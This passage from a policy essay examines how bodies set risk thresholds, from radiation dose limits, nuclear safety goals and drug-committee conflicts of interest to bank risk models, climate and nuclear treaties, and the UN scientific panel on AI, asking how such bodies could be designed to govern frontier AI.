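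In 1990 the ICRP accepted a higher estimated risk for workers at the dose limit than it had in 1977. The risk from a year at the limit is the dose multiplied by the risk per sievert. Under the 1977 figures, each year at the limit carried an eventual risk of fatal cancer of 0.05 Sv × 1% per Sv, or 1 in 2,000. Under the 1990 figures, the risk was 0.02 Sv × 4% per Sv, or 1 in 1,250. The ICRP had cut the dose limit by 60%, but its estimate of the risk per sievert had quadrupled. To keep the risk at 1 in 2,000, it would have needed a limit of 12.5 mSv.

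For the general public, the lower limit offset the higher risk estimate. The 1977 limit of 5 mSv implied a risk of 1 in 20,000 under the old estimate, and the 1990 limit of 1 mSv implies the same risk under the new one. (The ICRP had already made 1 mSv its main limit for the public in 1985.) The commission therefore accepted a higher estimated risk than before for workers, but not for the public. A committee that included trade unions might have chosen differently on the same evidence.

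The ICRP can reply that it sets the limit as a ceiling and also tells employers to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. British nuclear workers were receiving average doses of only 1 to 5 mSv a year. But the ceiling still matters to the few workers whose doses come close to it.

Governments turned the recommendations into law. The European Union issued a directive in 1996, and Britain followed with regulations in 1999. In a consultation draft for its next recommendations, the ICRP reported that nearly all countries had adopted the 1990 limits in their legislation. The United States, however, kept its limit for workers at 50 mSv because it had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not want to reopen them.

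The American decision shows that governments can refuse the ICRP's advice, so the commission is not a guardian in Robert Dahl's sense. But refusing is awkward, because a minister who wants a different limit seems to contradict the world's leading specialists, even if she accepts their estimate of the risk and disagrees only about how much of it workers should bear.

### The American safety goals

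The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In August 1986 it published two numerical goals for the risk from nuclear power plants. The chance that an average person living near a plant will die promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. The chance that people in the area will die of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their chance of dying of cancer from all other causes.

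About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals allowed 0.1% of each rate, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Statisticians could supply the accident and cancer rates, but the commissioners had to choose the percentage.

The NRC consulted for much longer than the Asilomar biologists. According to its *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, it sponsored two public workshops in 1981, published a draft in February 1982, and then collected written comments and held four public meetings that year. It began a two-year trial of the goals in March 1983. Many industry commenters thought 0.1% was too strict and wanted 1%, but the NRC kept 0.1%.

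That is evidence against the industry having dictated the result, though companies were involved early. A later NRC history discusses the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, and General Atomic, a reactor designer, before it discusses the agency's own proposal. Companies may also have asked for 1% expecting to settle for less.

The goals were a policy statement rather than a regulation, so an operator could not break the law simply by missing one. According to the NRC, their main effect was to shape its guidelines for deciding when an existing plant should have to make safety improvements. The goals' limited legal force may have made it easier for the commissioners to choose a strict number.

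### Britain's tolerability figures

Britain published its figures on tolerable risk because a lawyer, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended it. Layfield ran the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, he said the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, should publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could all give an opinion. The regulator published a first version on 4 February 1988 as "a contribution to public discussion", a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1988).

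The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains each figure by comparing it with a familiar danger.

| Yearly risk of death | How the regulator used it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should bear | Offshore oil work, coalface mining or roofing |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Death in a traffic accident |
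| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | An accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable if precautions continue | Electrocution at home |

The regulator distinguished a tolerable risk, which people live with for the sake of a benefit while expecting efforts to reduce it, from an acceptable one, which they will take more or less as it is. A company must reduce any risk between the tolerable and broadly acceptable levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

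The regulator based the risk limit for workers on the risk already present in the most dangerous large occupations. It then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, though twenty times would have been just as easy to defend. Both limits are judgements, and because they are explained through comparisons, people without training in physics can disagree with them.

In November 1988, the regulator published all the comments it had received. Michael Barnes, who led the next inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the figures in public and proposed a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. The regulator adopted this for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. It rejected his proposed average of 1 in 5,000 for workers because a company could lower its average by counting office staff who receive no radiation.

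The Health and Safety Executive admitted that many experts thought the public could not understand such numbers or did not want to see them. But it held that the people who bear a risk should join experts in judging whether it is tolerable, and it left the final weighing of nuclear power's risks and benefits to Parliament and the public. The commission above it had nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and a chairman appointed by a minister. The law barred the commission from telling the regulator how to decide a particular licence, which gave inspectors some protection from the commission's industry members.

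Political control was still fairly loose. Officials drafted the figures, and Parliament did not vote on 1 in 10,000. Two of the officials' outside advisers, Roger Clarke and John Dunster, also sat on the ICRP's Main Commission when it adopted the 1990 limits. The ICRP's limit for workers implies a risk of 1 in 1,250 a year, close to Britain's 1 in 1,000. Because Clarke and Dunster took part in both decisions, the similar figures are not independent confirmation of each other.

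### How capture happens

None of this proves that the nuclear industry captured the committees. An atomic energy agency may employ a scientist who is strict about radiation, and two bodies that share members may agree for good reasons. To find out whether industry ties change decisions, researchers need to compare many decisions by people with different ties.

Money is the most obvious route to capture. A committee member who earns consulting fees from a company may expect to lose them after a vote the company dislikes. Companies can also influence people they have never paid, because an official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason to avoid making enemies there.

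Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) measured this effect among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the patents were weaker. The study is observational, but these last two results make it less likely that examiners simply admired the work of the firms they later joined.

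The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found signs that those who later left for law firms had pursued cases more aggressively on average. A lawyer can attract employers by showing skill in court. A specialist in testing AI models might likewise impress a developer by finding a flaw that its own staff missed, so movement between companies and evaluators doesn't always weaken the evaluators.

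If a company decides which experiments a committee sees, the committee may reach the conclusion the company wants, even if its members are honest and have no financial interest. A shared outlook is harder to detect. People who trained in the same departments and attend the same meetings can come to regard an assumption as obvious, and a declaration of interests will not reveal it.

### Votes on American drug committees

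The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve new drugs. The committees vote in public, and for years the agency allowed some members with financial ties to take part if they declared those ties. Researchers therefore have an unusually good record of how individual experts voted and who was paying them.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds of members with no ties.

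Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company, odds 1.49 times as high mean a 60% chance, and odds 4.97 times as high mean an 83% chance.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds of favoring the company were 1.16 times those of members without ties, and chance could easily explain the difference. This result fits poorly with the view that every payment corrupts. Competing interests may offset one another, or specialists whom many companies want to hire may depend less on any one of them.

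The study doesn't prove that the money changed the votes, because nobody assigned the ties at random. A company is likely to invite doctors who already favor its drug onto its advisory board. Pham-Kanter adjusted for other differences between members, but she could not observe doctors' views before the first payment. Her results show that an exclusive tie helps predict a vote, which is reason enough for a regulator to be cautious.

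A bias in individual votes may also leave the result unchanged. If two of twelve members each become 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the company gains an average of a fifth of a vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing every member with a declared conflict would not have reversed the outcome of any vote they studied. That calculation assumes that conflicted members influenced only their own votes, but a respected specialist who speaks early may change several colleagues' minds.

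### Banks' own risk models

Drug companies must at least run trials that the FDA's staff can examine in detail. Before 2008, banking supervisors let the largest banks calculate much of their own risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors, writes standards for how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. It has no legal authority, but governments adopt its standards, as they do the ICRP's.

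The Basel Committee's original 1988 standard sorted loans into broad categories, each with a risk weight, and required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A bank with €1 billion in loans weighted at 100% needed €80 million in capital. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models to measure trading risks, and the Basel II agreement of 2004 let approved banks use their own models for loans too. If a bank's model gave the same loans a weight of 50%, the bank needed only €40 million in capital and could lend or pay out the other €40 million.

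At the end of June 2007, supervisors allowed the British bank Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. Expecting to need less, the bank announced in July that it would raise its interim dividend by about 30%. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The supervisors had let the bank plan to reduce its capital weeks before it needed help, although its models did not cause the run. Northern Rock failed mainly because it could no longer borrow in the money markets.

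Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig give stronger evidence in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans assessed with the models had lower official risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the lending staff knew the loans were risky.

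This design supports a causal claim better than the drug votes do, because the timing of the change helps to separate the effect of the rule from differences between banks. It shows that banks exploited the rule once they had it, but not whether they captured the Basel Committee when it wrote the rule. The evidence on capture is mostly documentary. Large banks lobbied to use their own models, and the Committee gave them much of what they wanted. But many supervisors also sincerely believed that a bank's detailed model must be better than five crude categories, and that mistake would have produced the same rule as pressure from the banks.

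This decision was also not the main cause of the financial crisis, because Basel II had only just taken effect in Europe and American commercial banks had not yet adopted it. The older permission for trading models had been in force longer and could have caused more damage.

The Basel Committee later limited the models without banning them. Under its 2017 reforms, a bank that uses its own models must eventually hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard method would require. AI regulators could similarly let a developer use its own tests to argue for lighter safeguards, but only down to a minimum set by an independent body's standard test.

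### The same routes in AI

AI developers have more control over the evidence than drug companies or banks do. They hold the unreleased models and the results of internal tests, and they usually decide how long outsiders may examine a model and which safeguards to switch off. None of the companies in the SaferAI study had promised to let evaluators publish freely. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but an evaluator with no financial tie still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

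A contract can prevent an evaluator from saying who paid for a test. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. The score may have been fair, but readers lacked the information to judge it.

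Developers also employ many of the people who could check them. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many employees receive part of their pay in shares, so a threshold that delays a model can reduce their savings. People who leave may still be under pressure. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused.

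These facts show that developers have the means to influence a committee, but not how much influence they have had. No AI committee has cast thousands of recorded votes on thresholds, so nobody can repeat Pham-Kanter's study for AI. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect thresholds, but they were judging a risk rather than measuring it.

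To make such a study possible, a new committee would need to record each member's votes, estimates and financial ties from the start, in a form researchers can use. It would also need to keep the estimates members made before they discussed the question. After a few years, outsiders could test whether members with shares in a developer gave systematically lower estimates of danger than colleagues who saw the same evidence.

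### Bias towards caution

A committee can also be biased towards overstating the danger. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of the independent research on AI catastrophe because they think the danger is serious. A researcher whose salary depends on such a grant has a reason not to conclude that the danger is small. In 2023 Politico reported that a network concerned about AI catastrophe was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics saw this as an attempt to steer legislation towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination.

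Influence from campaigners and funders could produce thresholds that are too strict or that cover the wrong dangers, though it is not capture as defined earlier because the committee would not be judging them. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries attended a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's account, participants warned against groupthink and said that people may prioritize different risks depending on their expertise and influence. They wanted the usual list of biological, cyber and autonomy risks to be reviewed regularly against a wider range of possible harms.

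Some critics of nuclear power think the International Commission on Radiological Protection is too close to the industry, while some supporters object that it presumes even small doses of radiation do harm. Alvin Weinberg pointed out, though, that direct experiments cannot settle whether they do. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a committee is balanced, since one side may be right.

There is much less evidence on bias from safety funding than on bias from industry ties. No study seems to compare AI risk estimates by funding source while holding expertise constant. Developers also have a larger financial motive, since they may lose billions if a threshold delays a product, while a foundation makes no profit from a strict one. But people can defend a cause as stubbornly as an investment, so grants from safety foundations should fall under the same disclosure rules as consulting fees.

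### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy and may be the weakest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt that the warning excused them, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Assignment was random, so disclosure caused the difference. However, the result may not carry over from a game with coins to a professional committee with a reputation to protect.

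Disclosure is still useful because it makes other remedies possible. A chair cannot ask a member to withdraw from a vote on her employer's model without knowing who employs her. Recusal works well for a decision about one company's product but badly for a threshold that would apply to every developer, because anyone with shares in any of them would have to withdraw.

Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about members with several ties may not carry over to AI. A drug company often gains if a committee rejects a competitor's drug, so a member's ties to both companies create opposing incentives. Developers that would all face the same AI threshold may all gain from a loose one, in which case a specialist who advises three of them would have three reasons to favour it. The exception is a threshold that only the leading developer would cross, which its competitors might welcome.

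Public funding can free a committee from dependence on developers and foundations. Governments would need to compete with the high pay developers offer and buy the computing power for independent tests. They would also gain influence over the committee, and a government that wants its national companies to win a race with another country has a stake in the committee's findings. A levy on developers, collected by law and spent by an independent body, would reduce this problem if companies could not withhold the money after an unwelcome result.

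Mixed membership helps most to counter a shared outlook among committee members. Britain put employers and employees on the same commission, so neither could define the problem alone. A nuclear worker or an economist could have helped the ICRP's 13 members when they moved from estimating cancer rates to judging which rates people should tolerate. But outside members achieve little if they depend on the specialists for every fact, so they need their own advisers and the power to ask for tests.

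Fixed terms stop a small circle from running a committee for decades. The ICRP appoints members for four years, but they can stay on, and Clarke went on to chair it from 1993 to 2005. A strict limit has a drawback, since members who must leave may look for their next job in the industry. A rule against working for a developer for a year or two afterwards would weaken that incentive, but it would make some good candidates refuse the post.

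Of the possible remedies, excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would sacrifice the most expertise. Nearly all the people who best understand how to train a frontier model work for a few companies or recently did, and a committee without them could miss dangers as easily as exaggerate them. The FDA has faced this problem. In 2007 Congress limited how many committee members with conflicts of interest the agency could use, and in 2012 it removed the cap after complaints that committees could not find enough specialists.

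The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, handles conflicts of interest better. It can invite specialists who have them to share what they know about whether a substance causes cancer, but those specialists do not take part in the final evaluation. An AI committee could question a developer's engineers about how their tests work and what the results mean, then ask them to leave before it estimates the danger. The engineers would have no vote on how much risk to tolerate, and neither would the other specialists if a legislature had already decided that.

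### Legislatures and lobbying

Moving the decision to a legislature does not remove the risk of capture. For the experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the people who wanted to attend were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available at least three times as often when their offices were told the attendees were donors.

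This experiment provides stronger evidence of cause than any study of drug committees, because the offices told about the donations were chosen at random. But it measured meetings, which matter less than votes, and it cannot show whether donors changed any law. Pham-Kanter measured votes but could not randomly assign the financial ties. The two results therefore don't show whether a company could more easily influence a committee or a parliament, and researchers do not appear to have compared the two bodies on the same decision.

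AI companies and their investors are trying to influence legislators. In 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Legislators know that voting for strict thresholds may bring an expensive campaign against them, a threat that members of an appointed committee do not face.

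Unlike committees, legislators answer to voters, debate in public and have opponents who want to expose them. These protections against capture work best on issues that voters follow. A change in a casualty figure might make the news, but a clause that lets developers choose their own tests probably won't, and company lawyers are likely to read it more closely than anyone else.

Dividing the work between two bodies makes a threshold harder to influence. If a committee estimates the danger and a legislature decides how much risk to tolerate, a company that wants a looser threshold may have to persuade one of them without the other noticing. That safeguard depends on the legislature having its own advisers. In Britain, Clarke and Dunster advised the regulator that published the tolerable level of risk while serving on the international commission that set the dose limits, so any mistake they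 made could have affected the work of both bodies.

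## Treaty bodies and the United Nations

A model trained in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in California or Washington. Setting a limit that protects people in both places, with both having a say, requires an agreement between governments. Governments have made such agreements before, on global warming, nuclear material and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They relied on scientists every time, but the part of the decision they gave scientists varied.

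### The Paris temperature goals

In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Eighteen years later, in Cancún in 2010, they agreed on a limit of 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and promised to review it. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most, wanted 1.5°C. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

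Scientists advised governments during the review, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has never recommended a temperature limit. Governments asked it for a report on 1.5°C only when they adopted the goal. The report, published 34 months later in October 2018, projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Keeping to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030.

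This order fits Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts. The government of a small island can judge better than a climatologist whether losing its reefs is tolerable. But governments chose the goal before they had a full account of what meeting it would require, and some might have chosen differently if they had read the 2018 report first.

Parties to the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. This usually gives any determined government a veto, although in Cancún the chair declared a consensus over Bolivia's objection.

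Breaching the Paris goals also has no automatic consequence. Each government decides its own emission cuts, and all of them review their collective progress every five years. The year 2024 was the first calendar year with an average temperature more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The goals concern the long-term average, so one year does not breach them, but even a clear breach would not oblige any country to do anything new. The goals set out how much warming governments say they will tolerate, and an AI capability threshold would also need a required response.

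### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not making any. In the early 1970s governments agreed that these checks should aim for the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but they did not define a significant quantity in their standard agreement. The agency defined it later in the decade, with advice from a standing group of experts whom its director general appoints. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

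The agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much fresh plutonium within a month, because a country might need only weeks to turn it into bomb parts.

Critics say the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and in 1994 the US Department of Energy disclosed that 4 kg is enough for a weapon. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled team could get a small nuclear explosion from about 1 kg, and that the agency should lower its figure. The agency's figure allows for material that a country would lose while making a first bomb, which explains part of the gap but probably not all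 of it.

A lower figure would also be harder to apply. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its operators can measure that flow to within 1%, they may be unsure about 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If a significant quantity were 1 kg, the same uncertainty would amount to eighty. The lower figure would not tell inspectors any more about where the plutonium was, but governments would have to either pay for much better measurement or admit that the agency could not meet its own aim.

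The International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kg for plutonium depends on physics and on a decision about whether to guard against a government building its first crude bomb or a team of experts with an advanced design. The governments that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty left that decision to the agency. AI developers make a similar choice when they define a threshold by what a novice could do with a model's help, or by what a well-funded team of PhDs could do with it.

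The number isn't in the treaty, so the agency can change it without asking every member to ratify an amendment. But it has kept the number at 8 kg for about half a century. Governments have more control over what happens after a violation. The agency's board of 35 member governments can decide by majority vote. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council.

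### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, without needing a new treaty for either change.

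Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. Any member government can then propose an adjustment to the treaty's limits, at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. The parties have relied on consensus so far, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

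Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol apply only to chemicals it already covers. To add a new group, governments need an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. In 2016 they agreed on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. It took effect in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

| | Who chose the limit | How they decide | How fast it can change |
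|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Governments | Consensus | No fixed procedure for changing the goals; a review of progress every five years |
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, with expert advice | The agency sets the figure under a board of 35 governments | At any time in principle; unchanged since the 1970s |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, with expert advice | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with majorities of both groups of countries | Expert reports at least every four years; binding six months after notice |

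The Montreal Protocol is the best model for setting AI thresholds, because experts regularly update the evidence while governments remain responsible for setting the limits. Governments could agree by treaty on which dangers to cover and how much risk to tolerate, then adjust the capability thresholds as tests improve. But the Protocol's four-year gap between expert reports would be far too long for AI, and covering a new kind of danger would still require amending the treaty.

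The ozone negotiators also had an easier problem. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. Inspectors can measure CFCs in tonnes, whereas AI experts still disagree about how to measure a dangerous capability.

### The United Nations panel on AI

The United Nations has no body that can set an AI threshold. In 2024 all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting to discuss that research. The first meeting was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

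The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like those of the IPCC. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries. China and the United States, which develop almost all leading models, hold four of the seats, two each. Germany also has two. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has a member, while Indonesia, with more than 280 million, does not. This uneven representation matters less than it would in a parliament, because the members are there for their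 knowledge.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Another 72 members did not vote, so about 61% of the membership voted for the list.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, speakers for Britain and the European Union said during the debate that the panel's legitimacy depended on its independence, and Britain asked the members to publish their rules for handling disagreement. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. The panel's first report lists each member's country but not their employer, which makes such conflicts of interest harder for readers to spot.

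The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work, a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The panel observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but that these thresholds "remain defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification". It also noted that governments mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share.

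The members described a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. They did not propose a threshold, say how much risk is tolerable or name anyone who should decide. Their mandate would have made it hard to recommend a specific limit. They also judged the evidence insufficient on some of the dangers a threshold would cover, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

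Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. This warning would be true at any risk above zero, so a government can't use it to decide where to set a limit.

Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, The National reported. The rule makes the findings more credible, but it will tend to exclude a danger that only a few specialists have noticed. The members warned that by the time policymakers have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

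A yearly report is also slow for this subject. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The next report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, though the panel can publish shorter briefs between reports.

### Reports with and without government approval

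The International AI Safety Report is older and does similar work outside the United Nations. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it, under an earlier name, after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the report. An advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations agreed on the procedures with him.

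Those governments can comment through the panel but do not vote on the text. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim edition from the British technology ministry, gives the chair "ultimate responsibility". Britain also provides the staff until the countries find a permanent international home for the report, according to the UK government (2025). The arrangement is quick, but it puts a lot of trust in one scientist and one host country.

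The IPCC gives governments much more control. Scientists write its reports, but delegates from member governments must approve each line of the summary for policymakers by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the research. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report.

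Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments can't easily disown a text they have accepted word by word. The record is mixed. Delegates approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal at the climate talks to "welcome" the report.

Government approval would probably have greater drawbacks for AI reports. Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so either government could object to a sentence that criticised its own companies. The panel's remark that developers' thresholds are not externally verified might have been removed if governments had had to approve it. Leaving scientists in charge of the factual findings, as both AI reports do, seems better. Government approval makes more sense for the threshold itself, which is partly a value judgement.

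The two AI reports are not independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the United Nations panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the warning about late evidence.

### How strong is the United Nations' claim?

The best argument for the United Nations is its near-universal membership. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It also considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to AI misuse, because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Their governments have no seat in the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, and no say over Californian law. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States.

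That equality looks less democratic when measured by population. The least populous two-thirds of member states contain about 8% of the world's people, so in principle they could pass a resolution opposed by governments representing the other 92%. Many of the governments are also unelected. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and estimated that 72% of people lived in the autocracies.

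Weighting votes by population would help with the first problem but worsen the second. Suppose a threshold needed the support of governments representing two-thirds of the world's people. China and India each have between 17% and 18%, so together they could block it. China's government would cast about half of that blocking vote on behalf of citizens who did not elect it.

Excluding undemocratic governments would be worse for this purpose, because it would leave out China, the second-largest developer of frontier models, and give its citizens no voice. An autocrat may also want to protect his country from a pandemic as much as an elected leader does, but he has a weaker claim to say how much risk his people accept, and he may welcome AI that helps him watch them. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires that democratic states consent and that outsiders be able to scrutinise the body. This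 is a reasonable compromise, because it allows autocracies to take part without treating their consent as sufficient.

A treaty also has a stronger democratic basis than a General Assembly resolution, which is usually only a recommendation. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and many democracies cannot join without their legislature's approval. A threshold set by treaty could therefore have the support of dozens of parliaments, unlike one set by a panel of experts. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree, which is a reason to doubt that the country would ratify such a treaty soon.

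Slowness is a more serious weakness. The United Nations took about 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the panel's first report, which sets no limits. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a network of separate bodies can keep up with AI, and they oppose consolidating governance in one place. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly suggested that national AI safety institutes work out shared risk thresholds with help from the OECD.

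IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that governments move quickly when they want to. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created in 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both began with fewer than 20 members that already agreed on the problem, so they show that a small group of governments can act quickly but don't show that all 193 UN member states could.

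One criticism in the same commentary is that, apart from member states, the Security Council heard only from technology executives and Bengio when it discussed AI in September 2026. Nobody spoke for civil society and no women spoke, although the council could have invited Ressa. The executives knew the technology and had good reason to be there. But a threshold would apply to their companies, so a council that hears mainly from them is open to capture even if its members represent the whole world.

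Great powers also have an indirect influence on the scientific panel, because the Secretary-General proposes its members and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much depends on the choice of Guterres's successor. The current panel members serve until February 2029, so his successor is likely to propose the next panel.

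The largest practical problem is that frontier AI is concentrated in two countries. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If every other country adopted a threshold and these two refused, the threshold would apply directly to very few frontier developers.

Other countries still have some leverage. The panel notes that the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC each hold at least 80% of the world market for a step in making advanced chips. A government could in theory make supplies conditional on safety rules, but it would risk retaliation from Washington or Beijing and might have to break existing contracts, so this is a last resort.

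### Proposals for an international AI body

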